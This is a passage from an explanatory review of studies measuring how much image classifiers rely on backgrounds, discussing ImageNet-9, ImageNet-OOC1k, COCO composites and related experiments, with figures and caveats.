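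Even when the true class was absent from a network's top five answers, 16.6% of those answers were among the 25 classes nearest to it. This suggests that scenery often narrows the choice to a group of similar classes. A coral reef may not reveal which fish is missing, but it makes a fish more likely than a truck. If a background either identified its class exactly or revealed nothing, the wrong answers would be unrelated to the true class, and shuffling the labels would make little difference.

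The distances between classes come from classifiers, which may treat two classes as similar partly because their photographs share scenery. Two reef fish, for example, could be close partly because of the reef. So although the errors are clearly systematic, they don't prove that a network can infer what kind of object is missing. The more distant answers aren't necessarily random either, since some match the visible scenery, such as "valley" for a picture of mountains.

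### Why the percentages don't form a trend

| Test | Training images | Classes | Object hidden by | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2016 | Backgrounds | 1,000 | Black box | 14.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2016 | Backgrounds | 127 | Black box | 41.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2016 | Whole photographs | 1,000 | Black box | 3.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | Backgrounds | 9 | Tiled strip | 50.3% |
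| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | Whole photographs (ImageNet) | 9 | Tiled strip | 11.9–20.7% |
| Bersch and colleagues, 2026 | Whole photographs | 1,000 | Inpainting | 13.3% (average of six) |

The 3.8% from 2016 and the 13.3% from 2026 come from tests that differ in several ways that affect the score, so the increase is not good evidence that networks now use backgrounds more than three times as much.

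The number of classes strongly affects how often a network can identify the class from the background alone. Zhu and colleagues' background score almost tripled, from 14.4% to 41.7%, when they merged 1,000 classes into 127. Suppose a network could be certain from a lawn that the missing object was a dog, but could infer nothing about the breed. It would be right less than 1% of the time if it had to guess among ImageNet's 120 breeds, but every time in ImageNet-9, where all dogs are one class.

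Zhu and colleagues covered the object with a black box in every validation image, even when the box hid almost the whole image. Bersch and colleagues instead replaced the object by inpainting and kept only the images where the result looked convincing.

*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) shows how much these choices can change the result. The researchers covered the objects with white patches and tested 32 networks on 31,801 validation images, using all 1,000 classes. The seven networks with individually listed scores ranged from 0.89% to 5.88%, well below the average on ImageNet-OOC1k. The researchers had left out images whose object fills less than 5% of the picture, such as those of ping-pong balls, because most networks still labelled them correctly with the object masked. This removed some of the most informative backgrounds from the test.

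Comparisons within one test are safer. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on unmodified images also tended to do better on backgrounds alone. Sehwag and colleagues' test showed a similar pattern. The lowest score came from ResNet-18, a small network that got 74.3% of the unmodified images right, and the highest came from a very large network that got 87.4% right.

Better networks may have learned more about scenery, but they may also be better at spotting leftover objects. Sehwag and colleagues warn that the boxes sometimes miss objects of the labelled class, such as some of the ants in a picture of several. A strong network could recognise a small ant that a weak one overlooks. Xiao and colleagues removed such pictures from their test set by hand and still found the increase, so leftover objects are unlikely to explain all of it.

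Photographs that never contained the object avoid the problem of masks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced *Spurious ImageNet*, a test set of real photographs that show a cue associated with a class but not the object itself. ImageNet classifiers still assign many of these pictures to the class, which confirms that the effect doesn't depend on editing. But the researchers chose the pictures to resemble known examples of such cues, so the results don't measure how informative an average background is.

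### The most and least predictable classes

Fatima and colleagues removed objects from the ImageNet validation images by inpainting and recorded how often a ConvNeXt network still identified each class. They list eleven classes for which the network's accuracy was high: snorkel, bobsled, maypole, potter's wheel, gondola, bearskin (a tall fur hat), volleyball, basketball, canoe, geyser and yellow lady's slipper (an orchid).

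For many of these classes, the informative part of the background is probably people or equipment, not a landscape. A picture of a bearskin without the hat may still show a guardsman in uniform, and a volleyball match without the ball still has players and a net. Piekarek and Szyc's networks could also hardly recognise maypoles cut out from their backgrounds, so the surroundings seem to carry much of the evidence for this class. Some of the other scores may reflect incomplete removal of the object. Steam from a geyser can drift beyond its bounding box, for example, and inpainting does not remove an object that has no box.

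The ten classes that Fatima and colleagues chose for their low accuracy are the box turtle and nine dog breeds, including the Chihuahua, the basset and the Shih-Tzu. Low accuracy on a breed means that the background rarely distinguishes, for example, a Chihuahua from a papillon, though it may still help to identify the animal as a dog.

Classes whose objects are small or off-centre tended to have more predictable backgrounds, but the correlation was weak. A small object leaves more scenery visible, but how informative that scenery is depends on what else appears in it.

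### Vision-language models

Bersch and colleagues tested a version of CLIP, a vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions and labels an image by finding the class name that fits it best. It scored above chance on backgrounds alone but lower than the BEiT and ConvNeXt networks. CLIP was also much less accurate than those networks on the composites, so its lower background score doesn't show that language training makes a model ignore scenery. Of its wrong answers on backgrounds, 19.8% were among the 25 nearest classes, far above the baseline of 2.86%.

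*SpurLens* (2025) measures how often chat models that accept images hallucinate, meaning that they report an object that isn't there. The researchers deleted the pieces of the model's input that represented the object, then compared how often the model reported it in pictures with and without a particular cue. For skis, goggles raised the hallucination rate by 56.7 percentage points in Qwen2-VL and 62.7 points in Llama 3.2. In LLaVA 1.6, the strongest cue for skis was a slope, which raised the rate by 66.0 points. For howler monkeys, the largest increases in the three models were only 2.7 to 9.3 points.

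These are differences between two groups of pictures, not background-only accuracies, so they can't be added to the table above. Each is the largest of several noisy differences found for that class and model, so it tends to overstate the real difference. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

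## How far classifiers follow the background when the object is visible

A network may learn a lot from backgrounds and still make little use of them when the object is easy to see. To test this, researchers keep the object, change the background and count how many predictions change.

### The background gap

The *background gap* is a network's accuracy on images with same-class backgrounds (Mixed-Same) minus its accuracy on images with random ones (Mixed-Rand). It depends strongly on the training set. Xiao and colleagues report the gap for three ResNet-50 networks.

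| Training set | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points |
| IN-9L (same nine classes, about four times the images) | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

The IN-9L network's error rate more than doubles, from 10.1% on Mixed-Same to 24.4% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points. A background from the wrong class lowers accuracy by slightly more than this, because about one Mixed-Rand background in nine comes from the right class by chance. If the network is as accurate on those images as on Mixed-Same, its accuracy on the others is 73.8%, which is 14.3 × 9/8 = 16.1 points lower than on Mixed-Same.

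The gap combines the gain from a matching background and the loss from a random one. Accuracy on Only-FG, where the object stands on black, gives a rough estimate of each. The IN-9L network scored 84.1% there, so a matching background raised accuracy by about 6 points and a random one lowered it by 8 to 9. The split is approximate because a black background is itself unusual and may lower accuracy.

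In the last two rows of the table, the network trained on all of ImageNet has less than half the gap of the IN-9L network, but the two score almost the same on Mixed-Rand. The ImageNet network's gap is smaller because it does worse on Mixed-Same, so it benefits less from a suitable background but copes hardly any better with an unsuitable one.

Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the smaller gap. The first was that ImageNet's finer classes force a network to rely on the object. They took 16 ImageNet categories from each of the nine classes and trained networks on the same images to tell apart either all 144 categories or progressively larger groups of them. The gap was 13.3 points with 144 classes, only 2.3 points smaller than with nine. The finer classes also lowered accuracy on unedited photographs.

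The second possible reason was the amount of training data. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes, the largest 16 times the smallest. Accuracy rose with more data, but the gap stayed almost the same. In the first two rows of the table, however, the gap is about 6 points smaller with four times the images. The subset experiment used a lower learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, and this might explain why the results differ. More data may therefore explain part of the smaller gap after all. The researchers left the rest as an open question and suggested that images from ImageNet's other classes might help. Of the methods they tried, only training on Mixed-Rand itself nearly closed the gap.

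### Searching for the worst background

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is the best-known figure from their work, and it is much larger than any of the gaps above.

Some backgrounds misled the classifier far more often than others. The most effective background from an insect picture made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. For 66.6% of the non-insect objects, at least one insect background caused this error. Most insect backgrounds caused it for only a few objects, but a small number did so for many.

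A search over many backgrounds can succeed almost every time even if a typical background rarely causes an error. The other eight classes have 3,600 test images between them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of their backgrounds had a chance of only 1 in 1,700 of misleading the network about a given object, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − (1 − 1/1,700)^3,600 ≈ 88%

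The example shows that 87.5% is compatible with a very low rate for ordinary backgrounds, but 1 in 1,700 is not an estimate of that rate, because real backgrounds aren't independent or equally effective. On Mixed-Rand composites, which have random backgrounds, the IN-9L network mislabelled 24.4% of images for any reason, so it named the background's class in at most 24.4% of them.

The problem was much rarer in unedited photographs. Xiao and colleagues looked for pictures where a network trained on ImageNet-9 gave the same wrong answer for the whole photograph and for its background alone, but recognised the object on a random background. These made up about 3% of the test photographs, while the network mislabelled about 14% in total. The 87.5% figure is useful for judging what an adversary who can choose the background could achieve, but is of very little use for judging photographs that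 nobody has chosen to cause an error.

### Accuracy falls as the mismatch grows

ImageNet-9 treats every background from another class as equally wrong, and every object as a single unit. Later test sets added detail about both backgrounds and objects. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) concentrated on objects. Its dataset, RIVAL10, sorts ImageNet photographs into ten classes, each made from two ImageNet categories. Every picture has a mask for the whole object and labels for 18 attributes, such as "hairy", "metallic" or "wet". Each attribute that is present also has a mask, although for these three and four others it is the mask of the whole object. Researchers can use the masks to alter the object, the background or some individual attributes separately.

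ImageNet-OOC1k adds detail to the background instead. Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by their distance from each background's original object, using the class weight vectors of five convolutional networks and five vision transformers. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, analyse an image starting from small neighbouring regions, while vision transformers cut it into patches and compare them all. By this measure, the classes closest to "hen" are other birds, and those closest to "holster" are weapons.

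All 35 networks tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points (14.5 on average) from the 25 closest classes to the 25 most distant. The odds of a correct answer fell by about 4% for every 100 places down the ranking. CLIP showed the same decline. About a third of the average decline reflects differences in difficulty, mainly between cut-outs.

The decline is an average over backgrounds, and not every background follows it. Bersch and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between distance and accuracy for each of 260 backgrounds, using five networks. The correlation is −1 if accuracy falls at every step and +1 if it rises at every step. It was −0.5 or lower for 129 backgrounds, but positive for 76, and above 0.5 for 25 of those. If distance made no difference, chance would put only about three backgrounds above 0.5, so most of the 25 are probably not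 noise. But this part of the analysis didn't correct for the difficulty of the cut-outs, so the distant objects may be easier to recognise on some backgrounds.

#### Is the measure circular?

Eight of the ten classifiers behind the distances were also among the 35 tested, so the decline could be partly built into the measure.

In a simplified account of the last layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers and gives each class a higher score the more closely this list aligns with the class's weight vector. If the scenery from a photograph of a hen still pushes the list towards the vector for "hen", it also raises the scores of classes with similar vectors, such as other birds, more than the score for a truck. For this reason alone, accuracy would tend to fall as the distance between the object's class and the background's original class grows, although similar classes are also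 easier to confuse, which works in the opposite direction. On this account, the decline is real evidence that scenery affects the answer, but the distance measure partly determines which objects lose the most accuracy.

Bersch and colleagues checked whether the overlap between the two groups of networks caused the decline. If it did, accuracy should fall most for the eight networks that belong to both groups. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for those eight, 17.2 points for six related networks that had not contributed to the distances, and 13.3 points for 21 networks from other families.

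Next, they ranked the composites by each contributing network's own distances. For seven of the eight networks, accuracy fell by an average of 11.4 points with their own distances and 11.1 with those of other networks. The exception was ResNet-101, whose accuracy fell by 24.3 points with its own distances and 10.9 with those of other networks. But its distances also lowered accuracy in the other 34 networks by 20.5 points, so they don't seem to be specially matched to ResNet-101.

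The most informative check used distances from outside the original group. The researchers started with three networks that had learned from images without labels, trained a new last layer on each to recognise ImageNet classes, and calculated distances from those layers. With these distances, accuracy fell by 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points. But when they measured distance by how similarly one of these networks represents the classes' photographs, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above where it started. Distances in WordNet also gave a U-shaped curve.

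These checks rule out the simplest version of the objection, that a network's accuracy declines only with distances computed from its own features. But "distant" still means that networks trained to separate ImageNet classes use very different features for them. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy falls as a scene becomes stranger to a person. Bersch and colleagues note that nobody has compared their distances with human judgements.

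### When parts of the image give the right answer

When a network misclassifies a composite, it may never have recognised the object, or it may have recognised it in part of the image, but that evidence did not decide the answer. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of error in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 square patches. The network collects information from the patches in an additional list of numbers, called the class token, and bases its answer on that token.

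The researchers applied the network's last layer directly to the numbers for each patch to see what class that patch would indicate by itself. They counted a wrong final answer as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches gave exactly the right class. This happened in 14.1% of 75,000 composites. The network was wrong on 42.8% of all the composites, so about a third of its errors were of this kind.

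Most of the found-but-lost answers were only narrowly wrong. The correct class was among the network's five best guesses in 98.7% of these cases, and it was typically second. When fewer than 20 patches gave the correct class, it was among the five best guesses only 37% of the time. By the end of processing, about 54 patches gave the correct class in found-but-lost cases, compared with about 142 in the clearest successes.

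The researchers then tested whether they could use this evidence to correct the classifier's answers. In found-but-lost cases, the patches that supported the true class often formed a compact cluster, while those that supported the wrong answer were more scattered. They therefore replaced the first guess with the second when the second had the more compact cluster, the two scores were close, and the two classes were not similar. This corrected 4,705 wrong answers and made 456 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

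That figure is probably optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen on the same images used to measure it. With the same thresholds, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other transformers. In the smallest, ViT-S/16, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it corrected found-but-lost ones.

A "correct" patch doesn't necessarily show part of the object. Patches exchange information at every stage of a transformer, so a patch of sky can end up indicating "airliner" because of the aircraft beside it.

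Found-but-lost errors also explain little of the drop in accuracy as the mismatch between object and background grows. Their share changed only modestly, and most of the lost accuracy came from composites where few patches indicated the right class. On very unsuitable backgrounds, ViT-B/16 therefore usually fails because evidence for the object hardly appears in the patches.

### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

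The COCO composites have only eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, so Li could ask which pairing of objects with backgrounds is hardest. Each pairing gives every kind of object a different kind of background, for example trucks on the sea and cats on grass. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings.

Like the search for adversarial backgrounds, a search for the hardest pairing will exaggerate the drop in accuracy if the researcher measures it on the same networks and photographs used in the search. Li therefore divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves with a similar range of accuracy, used the first half to find the hardest pairing, and tested the second half on it. On the photographs used in the search, the second half's accuracy was 7.4 points lower on the hardest pairing than on random ones. But once Li allowed for having chosen the pairing using those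 photographs, the uncertainty was too large to show that the drop would carry over to others.

The better test used new photographs as well as new classifiers. The 14 classifiers that had passed the check on pasting averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a difference of 6.6 percentage points (90% interval 4.2 to 8.8). On a third set of photographs, the difference was 7.1 points across all 20 classifiers in the second half.

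Most of the loss comes from two of the eight combinations. The last column below gives the share of each object's COCO training photographs that also contain the background.

| Object and background | Loss against random pairings | Seen together in COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane on building | 22.9 points | 37% |
| Truck on sea | 13.9 points | 2% |
| Bus on concrete wall | 6.9 points | 19% |
| Cat on grass | 6.4 points | 5% |
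| Horse on snow | 2.6 points | 3% |
| Dog on sky | 1.3 points | 18% |
| Train on tree | 0.2 points | 60% |
| Car on clouds | −1.8 points | 16% |

Airplanes and trucks account for 70% of the total. Li also repeated the search without airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea. The hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy on the new photographs by about 3 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. This estimate was too uncertain to meet the standard Li had set in advance.

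The rarity of a combination in COCO doesn't explain well which combinations in the table were difficult. Airplanes appear with buildings in more than a third of their COCO photographs, yet the classifiers did worst on this combination. Horses rarely appear with snow, but accuracy on horses in snow fell little. However, the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where airplanes may appear mainly against the sky, so COCO frequencies may be the wrong ones to compare.

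The scoring method may also matter. A classifier's prediction is whichever of the eight object labels receives the highest total probability, so it can't be "building". Every misclassified airplane is therefore labeled as another object, such as a bus or a train. A street building could plausibly increase the probability of both those labels, but the published averages don't show which wrong labels the classifiers predicted.

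The table compares each background with the other seven, which is why cars on clouds can show a gain. Li also compared the backgrounds with plain grey. In the half used to choose the pairing, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points, and even the sky lowered it by more than 5. None of the 64 combinations clearly raised accuracy above the level on grey. With large, centred objects, scenery in this test mainly lowered accuracy, by an amount that depended on the type of scenery.

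The hardest pairing was not clearly harder than the worst of 200 random pairings, which Li also selected using the first half of the classifiers. On new photographs, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and the worst random pairing lowered it by 5.3 when measured in the same way, a difference within the margin of error.

### Are better networks misled less?

In 2020, two groups found that more accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were better at naming the class from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on Mixed-Rand grew faster than accuracy on backgrounds alone. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the background gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate. Sehwag and colleagues saw the same pattern in 32 networks when they replaced the scenery with white or a texture. Their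 test had no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so the more accurate networks may have done better partly because they cope better with cut-out objects.

These findings are compatible if better networks improve at recognising both the object and the background. If the log-odds from the two are added, a given amount of background evidence changes fewer answers when the object evidence is stronger. A network could then give the background as much weight as before but be misled by it less often.

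The results for ImageNet-9 partly support this reading. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so odds give a better comparison. Xiao and colleagues trained five different networks on IN-9L, and their gaps ranged from 22.0 points for the least accurate to about 13 for the two most accurate. But moving from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand divided the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 to 2.9 in all five, with no trend as accuracy rose. For the five ImageNet networks, the factor was between 1.4 and 1.9, with at most a weak decline as accuracy rose. The better networks of 2020 therefore made fewer errors on unsuitable backgrounds, but there is little sign that the background had lost influence relative to the object.

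More recent tests also find smaller losses in stronger networks. On ImageNet-BG's real backgrounds, ConvNeXt-L lost 9.5 points over all classes, compared with 14.2 for the older ResNet-152. Piekarek and Szyc also report a loss of no more than 6.4% for ConvNeXt-L, which presumably excludes some of the classes with poor cut-outs. They conclude that even the latest models they tested fall short of human performance.

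Li's composites give stronger evidence that the trend is more than a matter of scale. Accuracy on them averaged about 50%, so most classifiers had plenty of room to fall, yet those with higher ImageNet accuracy lost less. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the loss was −0.80 on the new photographs. However, in the 79 pairs of classifiers where one was reliably more accurate over all combinations, the hardest pairing did not reliably reverse the order of any.

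Training data may be part of the reason. On the new photographs, the 15 classifiers in the second half that had trained only on the standard ImageNet set lost 7.2 points on average, compared with 4.6 for the five that had trained on more. Classifiers with extra data also tend to be more accurate, so this comparison can't separate the effect of data from that of accuracy. High accuracy did not remove the effect altogether. The strongest classifier in that half, EVA Giant, gets 88.9% of ImageNet's validation images right, but it still lost 4.6 points on the new photographs, which is probably not due to chance. Its loss of 1.7 points on the first set of photographs could be.

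## What the background adds to accuracy on ordinary photographs

The background of an ordinary photograph usually suits the object, so it should help classification more often than it misleads. To measure how much it helps, researchers compare accuracy on the original photographs with accuracy on versions whose background has been replaced, for example with random scenery, scenery from the same class, or plain black. Their estimates range from less than 2 points of accuracy to 35% of all images. Most of the disagreement comes from what replaced the background and whether the researchers retrained the network on the altered images.

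### Photographs that need their background

Xiao and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-9 test images by whether a network correctly classified three versions of each: the whole photograph, the object on a random background (from Mixed-Rand), and the tiled background without the object (from Only-BG-T). They used the Mixed-Rand version as a proxy for the object alone and the Only-BG-T version as a proxy for the background alone.

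| Category | Whole photograph | Object on random background | Background alone | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right | About 35%, together with the next row |
| Background and object required | Right | Wrong | Wrong | (see above) |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong | About 3% |
| Background and object fool | Wrong | Right | Right | Close to zero |
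| Background irrelevant | Right or wrong | Same as whole photograph | Either | About 62% |

The 35% and the 3% are Xiao and colleagues' figures for training on unedited photographs. The other two shares follow from that network's accuracies of 85.95% on whole photographs and 53.58% on Mixed-Rand. If the network classified 35% of the images correctly only as whole photographs, it classified about 51% correctly both ways and about 2.6% correctly only on the random background. That 2.6% agrees with the 3%, allowing for rounding, and leaves almost nothing for the category in which object and background each point to the right class but the network misclassifies the whole photograph.

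"Irrelevant" is too strong a name for the last category, because the category is based only on whether the network's answers were right. The background may still have changed one wrong answer to another, or made the network more confident in a correct one.

The background appears to help with more than ten times as many images as it hurts, but this ratio depends partly on how hard the composites are to classify. A photograph can count toward the 35% if its composite is misclassified for any reason, but toward the 3% only if its composite is classified correctly. Anything that makes composites harder to classify therefore raises the 35% and lowers the 3%.

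A network can misclassify a composite for reasons other than the loss of a helpful scene. The random background may mislead it, as when a beetle is pasted onto a coral reef and the network labels the image "fish". The network might have recognised the same beetle on a blank page, in which case the reef caused the error. Compositing artefacts can also cause errors. The same network's accuracy was 73.80% on composites with backgrounds from the right class (Mixed-Same), already 12.2 points lower than on whole photographs. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points on black backgrounds, to 63.23%, and by 32.4 points on random ones. Each object was also tested on only one random background, and another might have given a different result.

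Some Mixed-Rand backgrounds match by chance, which has a smaller effect in the other direction. Without them, the network's accuracy would be about 2.5 points lower. On balance, 35% is still an upper estimate of the share of images that need a helpful background.

It also describes a network trained on only about 45,000 photographs. The IN-9L network, trained on more photographs, classified 96.32% of whole photographs and 75.60% of Mixed-Rand images correctly. The share of images it classified correctly only as whole photographs must therefore be between 20.7%, the difference between those accuracies, and 24.4%, its error rate on Mixed-Rand.

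### Retraining without a helpful background

Training on whole photographs doesn't require a network to classify objects without their backgrounds, so the network is unprepared when the background changes at test time. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on each of the edited versions, four of which are useful here.

| Training images | Accuracy on whole photographs | Accuracy on the kind of image it trained on |
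|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95% | 85.95% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01% | 74.40% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23% | 71.53% |
| Only-FG (object on black) | 54.62% | 84.20% |

The differences below are calculated from accuracies reported by Xiao and colleagues. On whole photographs, the Mixed-Rand network scored 12.7 points lower than the Original network. The Mixed-Same network, whose training backgrounds still matched the class, scored 10.9 points lower than the Original, so making the backgrounds random lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points. When each mixed network was tested on its own kind of image, their accuracies differed by 2.9 points.

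With 4,050 test images, sampling error alone could shift these small differences by up to about 2 points. The same three networks show similar drops in accuracy on the IN-9L test images, 11.2 points for the change from Original to Mixed-Same and 1.7 for the change to Mixed-Rand.

Some of the 10.9 points lost on Mixed-Same may reflect missing context that only the original scene provides, as well as damage from cutting and pasting. Scenery may therefore be worth more than 2 or 3 points. Mixed-Same makes the object and the background independent given the class, which they are not in real photographs. A penguin moved to a rainforest, for example, loses its ice, its shadow and any clue to its size from the things around it.

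Poor cut-outs do not seem to be the main cause of the loss. The Only-FG network, which was trained and tested on cut-outs made in the same way, scored 84.20%, only 1.8 points below the Original network's score on whole photographs. The cut-outs must therefore keep most of the information needed to tell the nine classes apart.

However, a black background also makes classification easier because it reveals the object's exact position and outline. The Mixed-Rand network was also given cut-outs without useful scenery, but it had to locate each object against a distracting background. It scored 12.7 points lower than the Only-FG network did on black backgrounds.

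The background adds 1.8 points of accuracy compared with showing the object already isolated, and 14.4 points (85.95 minus 71.53) compared with equally prominent scenery that carries no information. The 14.4 is more relevant to ordinary photographs, because the objects in them aren't isolated. It is probably too high, though, since a composite with seams and tiled patches may be harder to search than a natural scene.

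#### Why an informative background adds so little

Random backgrounds lower the mixed networks' accuracy by only 2.9 points, even though a network trained on tiled backgrounds can correctly classify half of them. This is partly because the object usually provides stronger evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network is equally confident about every object and that its errors fall evenly on the other eight classes. At 71.5% accuracy, the odds in favour of its answer over any one other class are about 20 to 1. A background that indicates the right class 50% of the time gives odds of only 8 to 1. The object would therefore outweigh the background whenever they disagreed, and the background would never change an answer. The background can raise accuracy only because some objects are much less clear than average.

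The Mixed-Same network also seems to have learned less about objects because it could use the scenery. On black backgrounds it scored 61.65%, while the Mixed-Rand network scored 74.89%. The 2.9 points are therefore what one network gained after learning both cues together, and scenery could add more to a network that had learned the objects as well as the Mixed-Rand network did.

### Removing the scenery at test time

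Many published estimates come from removing the background without retraining the network. Bersch and colleagues placed cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise whose brightness, as in most photographs, varied more at coarse scales than at fine ones. Averaged over the three backgrounds, six representative networks were about 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the original images. All 35 of their networks showed a similar pattern.

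Accuracy was similar with black, white and noise backgrounds, so the loss probably isn't mainly a reaction to one strange colour, such as the black of the rectangles that disrupted earlier tests. Effects that all three backgrounds share could still contribute. The researchers converted each mask to either keep or remove each pixel entirely, which leaves a sharp edge around the object, and some cut-outs are incomplete.

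Other networks lost different amounts when they had trained on whole photographs and then saw only the object.

| Networks | Whole photograph | Object only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, ImageNet-9 | 85.95% | 63.23% (on black) | 22.7 points |
| Xiao and colleagues, IN-9L | 96.32% | 84.12% (on black) | 12.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlexNet | 58.19% | 50.73% (cropped) | 7.5 points |
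| Bersch and colleagues, six networks | n/a | n/a (black, white and noise) | 12–16 points |

Zhu and colleagues gave AlexNet the object's bounding box, enlarged to fill the frame. This crop has no cut edges around the object and keeps a little background in the corners, which may explain why accuracy falls less. The difference between Xiao and colleagues' two networks suggests that training on more images makes a network less dependent on having some kind of background, although the networks' background gaps gave mixed evidence on this.

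A network that never relied on backgrounds can even be less accurate when they are present. The Mixed-Rand network scored 74.89% on objects against black backgrounds and 73.23% on whole photographs. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained and tested an AlexNet on cropped objects. It scored 60.82%, compared with 58.19% for one trained and tested on whole photographs, even though it had fewer than half as many training images. However, the crops relied on annotated boxes that already located the object, which an ordinary user of a classifier doesn't have.

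### Why plain grey can beat real scenery

In Li's composites, none of the 64 combinations of object and background gave clearly higher accuracy than plain grey. The largest estimated gain was 1.3 points, for trains on buildings. Li had decided in advance to count a background as helpful only if the lower bound of its effect exceeded 1 point, and the highest lower bound was zero. Only six combinations had a positive estimate, and all six involved trains or dogs. Across the 64 combinations, scenery lowered accuracy by an average of about 11 points.

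Li searched for the pairing that gave each object a different background and kept accuracy as high as possible. Even with this pairing, accuracy was an average of 2.5 points lower than with grey backgrounds.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the 12 to 16 points that Bersch and colleagues' networks lost without scenery, because the two tests have different baselines. Bersch and colleagues compared a plain background with the object's original photograph, so their loss includes whatever the original scene contributed and any damage from cutting the object out. Li compared a plain background with a new one, so the object had been cut out of its original scene in both conditions.

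Li's finding shows only that pasting a square of sky or concrete behind an airplane doesn't restore the accuracy gained from the original background. The squares leave out the people, equipment and other objects that are often the helpful part of a real background, so the finding doesn't rule out that a real airport helps a model classify the airplane.

Scenery can also inform and distract at once. Li's results for single objects show both effects.

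| Object and background | Compared with plain grey | Compared with the average of the eight backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane on sky | −5.5 points | +24.3 points |
| Airplane on clouds | −4.2 points | +25.6 points |
| Cat on concrete wall | −2.0 points | +11.9 points |

These backgrounds suit their objects, with sky appearing in 64% of COCO's airplane photographs and a concrete wall in 45% of its cat photographs. Classifiers did much better on these backgrounds than on the others, and the same three combinations of object and background passed Li's test for a reliable advantage on new photographs. But classifiers did no better on them than on a grey background, which distracts less and makes the object's outline easy to see.

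The classifiers averaged about 50% on the composites, which puts their accuracy on grey backgrounds at roughly 60%, low enough that scenery could have raised it. The lack of gains may have more to do with the size of the objects, because the background adds less information when the object is large and centred.

In ImageNet-9, networks did classify objects more accurately on pasted scenery than on a plain background. The network trained on the original photographs scored 10.6 points higher on Mixed-Same than on black backgrounds, and the IN-9L network scored 5.8 points higher. The pasted backgrounds came from ImageNet photographs and could include other objects, and the networks had trained specifically to separate the nine classes whose scenery those backgrounds showed. Whether pasted scenery helps therefore depends on what it contains, how well it fits the object, and how the classifier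 was trained.

### Adding a background network to an object network

A more direct way to find out what scenery adds is to combine the predictions of a network that recognises objects with those of a network given only the background. Zhu and colleagues did this with their AlexNets. They fed the object's box to one network and the remaining scenery to the other, then took a weighted sum of the two networks' scores for each class.

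Their best object network had trained on crops where ImageNet supplied a box, and on whole photographs where it didn't. The researchers combined it with either the background network or the network trained only on whole photographs, and ran each combination with and without the annotated boxes. When they ran it without them, they used an algorithm called EdgeBox to propose 100 boxes per image that might contain an object, and averaged the networks' scores across those boxes.

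| Networks | Top-1 accuracy, annotated boxes | Top-1 accuracy, proposed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 14.41% | 8.30% |
| Object only | 61.29% | 45.58% |
| Object and background | 62.52% | 48.08% |
| Whole photograph only | 58.19% | 58.19% |
| Object and whole photograph | 65.63% | 60.36% |

The background network added 1.2 points when the boxes were accurate and 2.5 when they were not. Those gains are small, but too large to be sampling noise with 50,000 test images. A second object network, trained only on crops, added 0.9 and 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues don't report how they chose the weights. If they tuned the weights on the test images, the gains are slightly too high.

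The gain may be larger with proposed boxes because scenery helps more when the evidence for the object is weaker. Another possible reason is that inaccurate boxes left part of the object in the "background", where the background network could use it. For about 19% of the objects, none of the 100 boxes closely matched the annotated box, and even in the other images most of the boxes presumably missed. The background network's accuracy fell to 8.3% with these boxes, so it can't have benefited much overall, but it may have helped in some cases where the object network received only a fragment of the object.

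Combining the object network with the whole-photograph network gave a larger gain, 4.3 points over the object network when the boxes were accurate. Not all of that gain can be credited to the background. The whole-photograph network's input also includes the object, and averaging two separately trained networks often raises accuracy because they make different mistakes. Zhu and colleagues argue that averaging does not necessarily explain the gain. They averaged the whole-photograph network over 100 crops of each image instead of the usual 10, and its accuracy barely changed (58.08%). Adding the object network, with proposed boxes, raised it to 60.80%. This rules out the extra crops as the explanation, but the gain could still come from having a second network. Pairing two networks both trained on whole photographs would have tested that.

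The gain from the background network has a similar but less serious weakness. That network never trained on the object and is right only 14% of the time, so it has little to add except information about scenery. The 1 to 2.5 points it added are therefore the cleaner estimate of how much scenery helped an AlexNet that already had a separate view of the object.

### When context helps most

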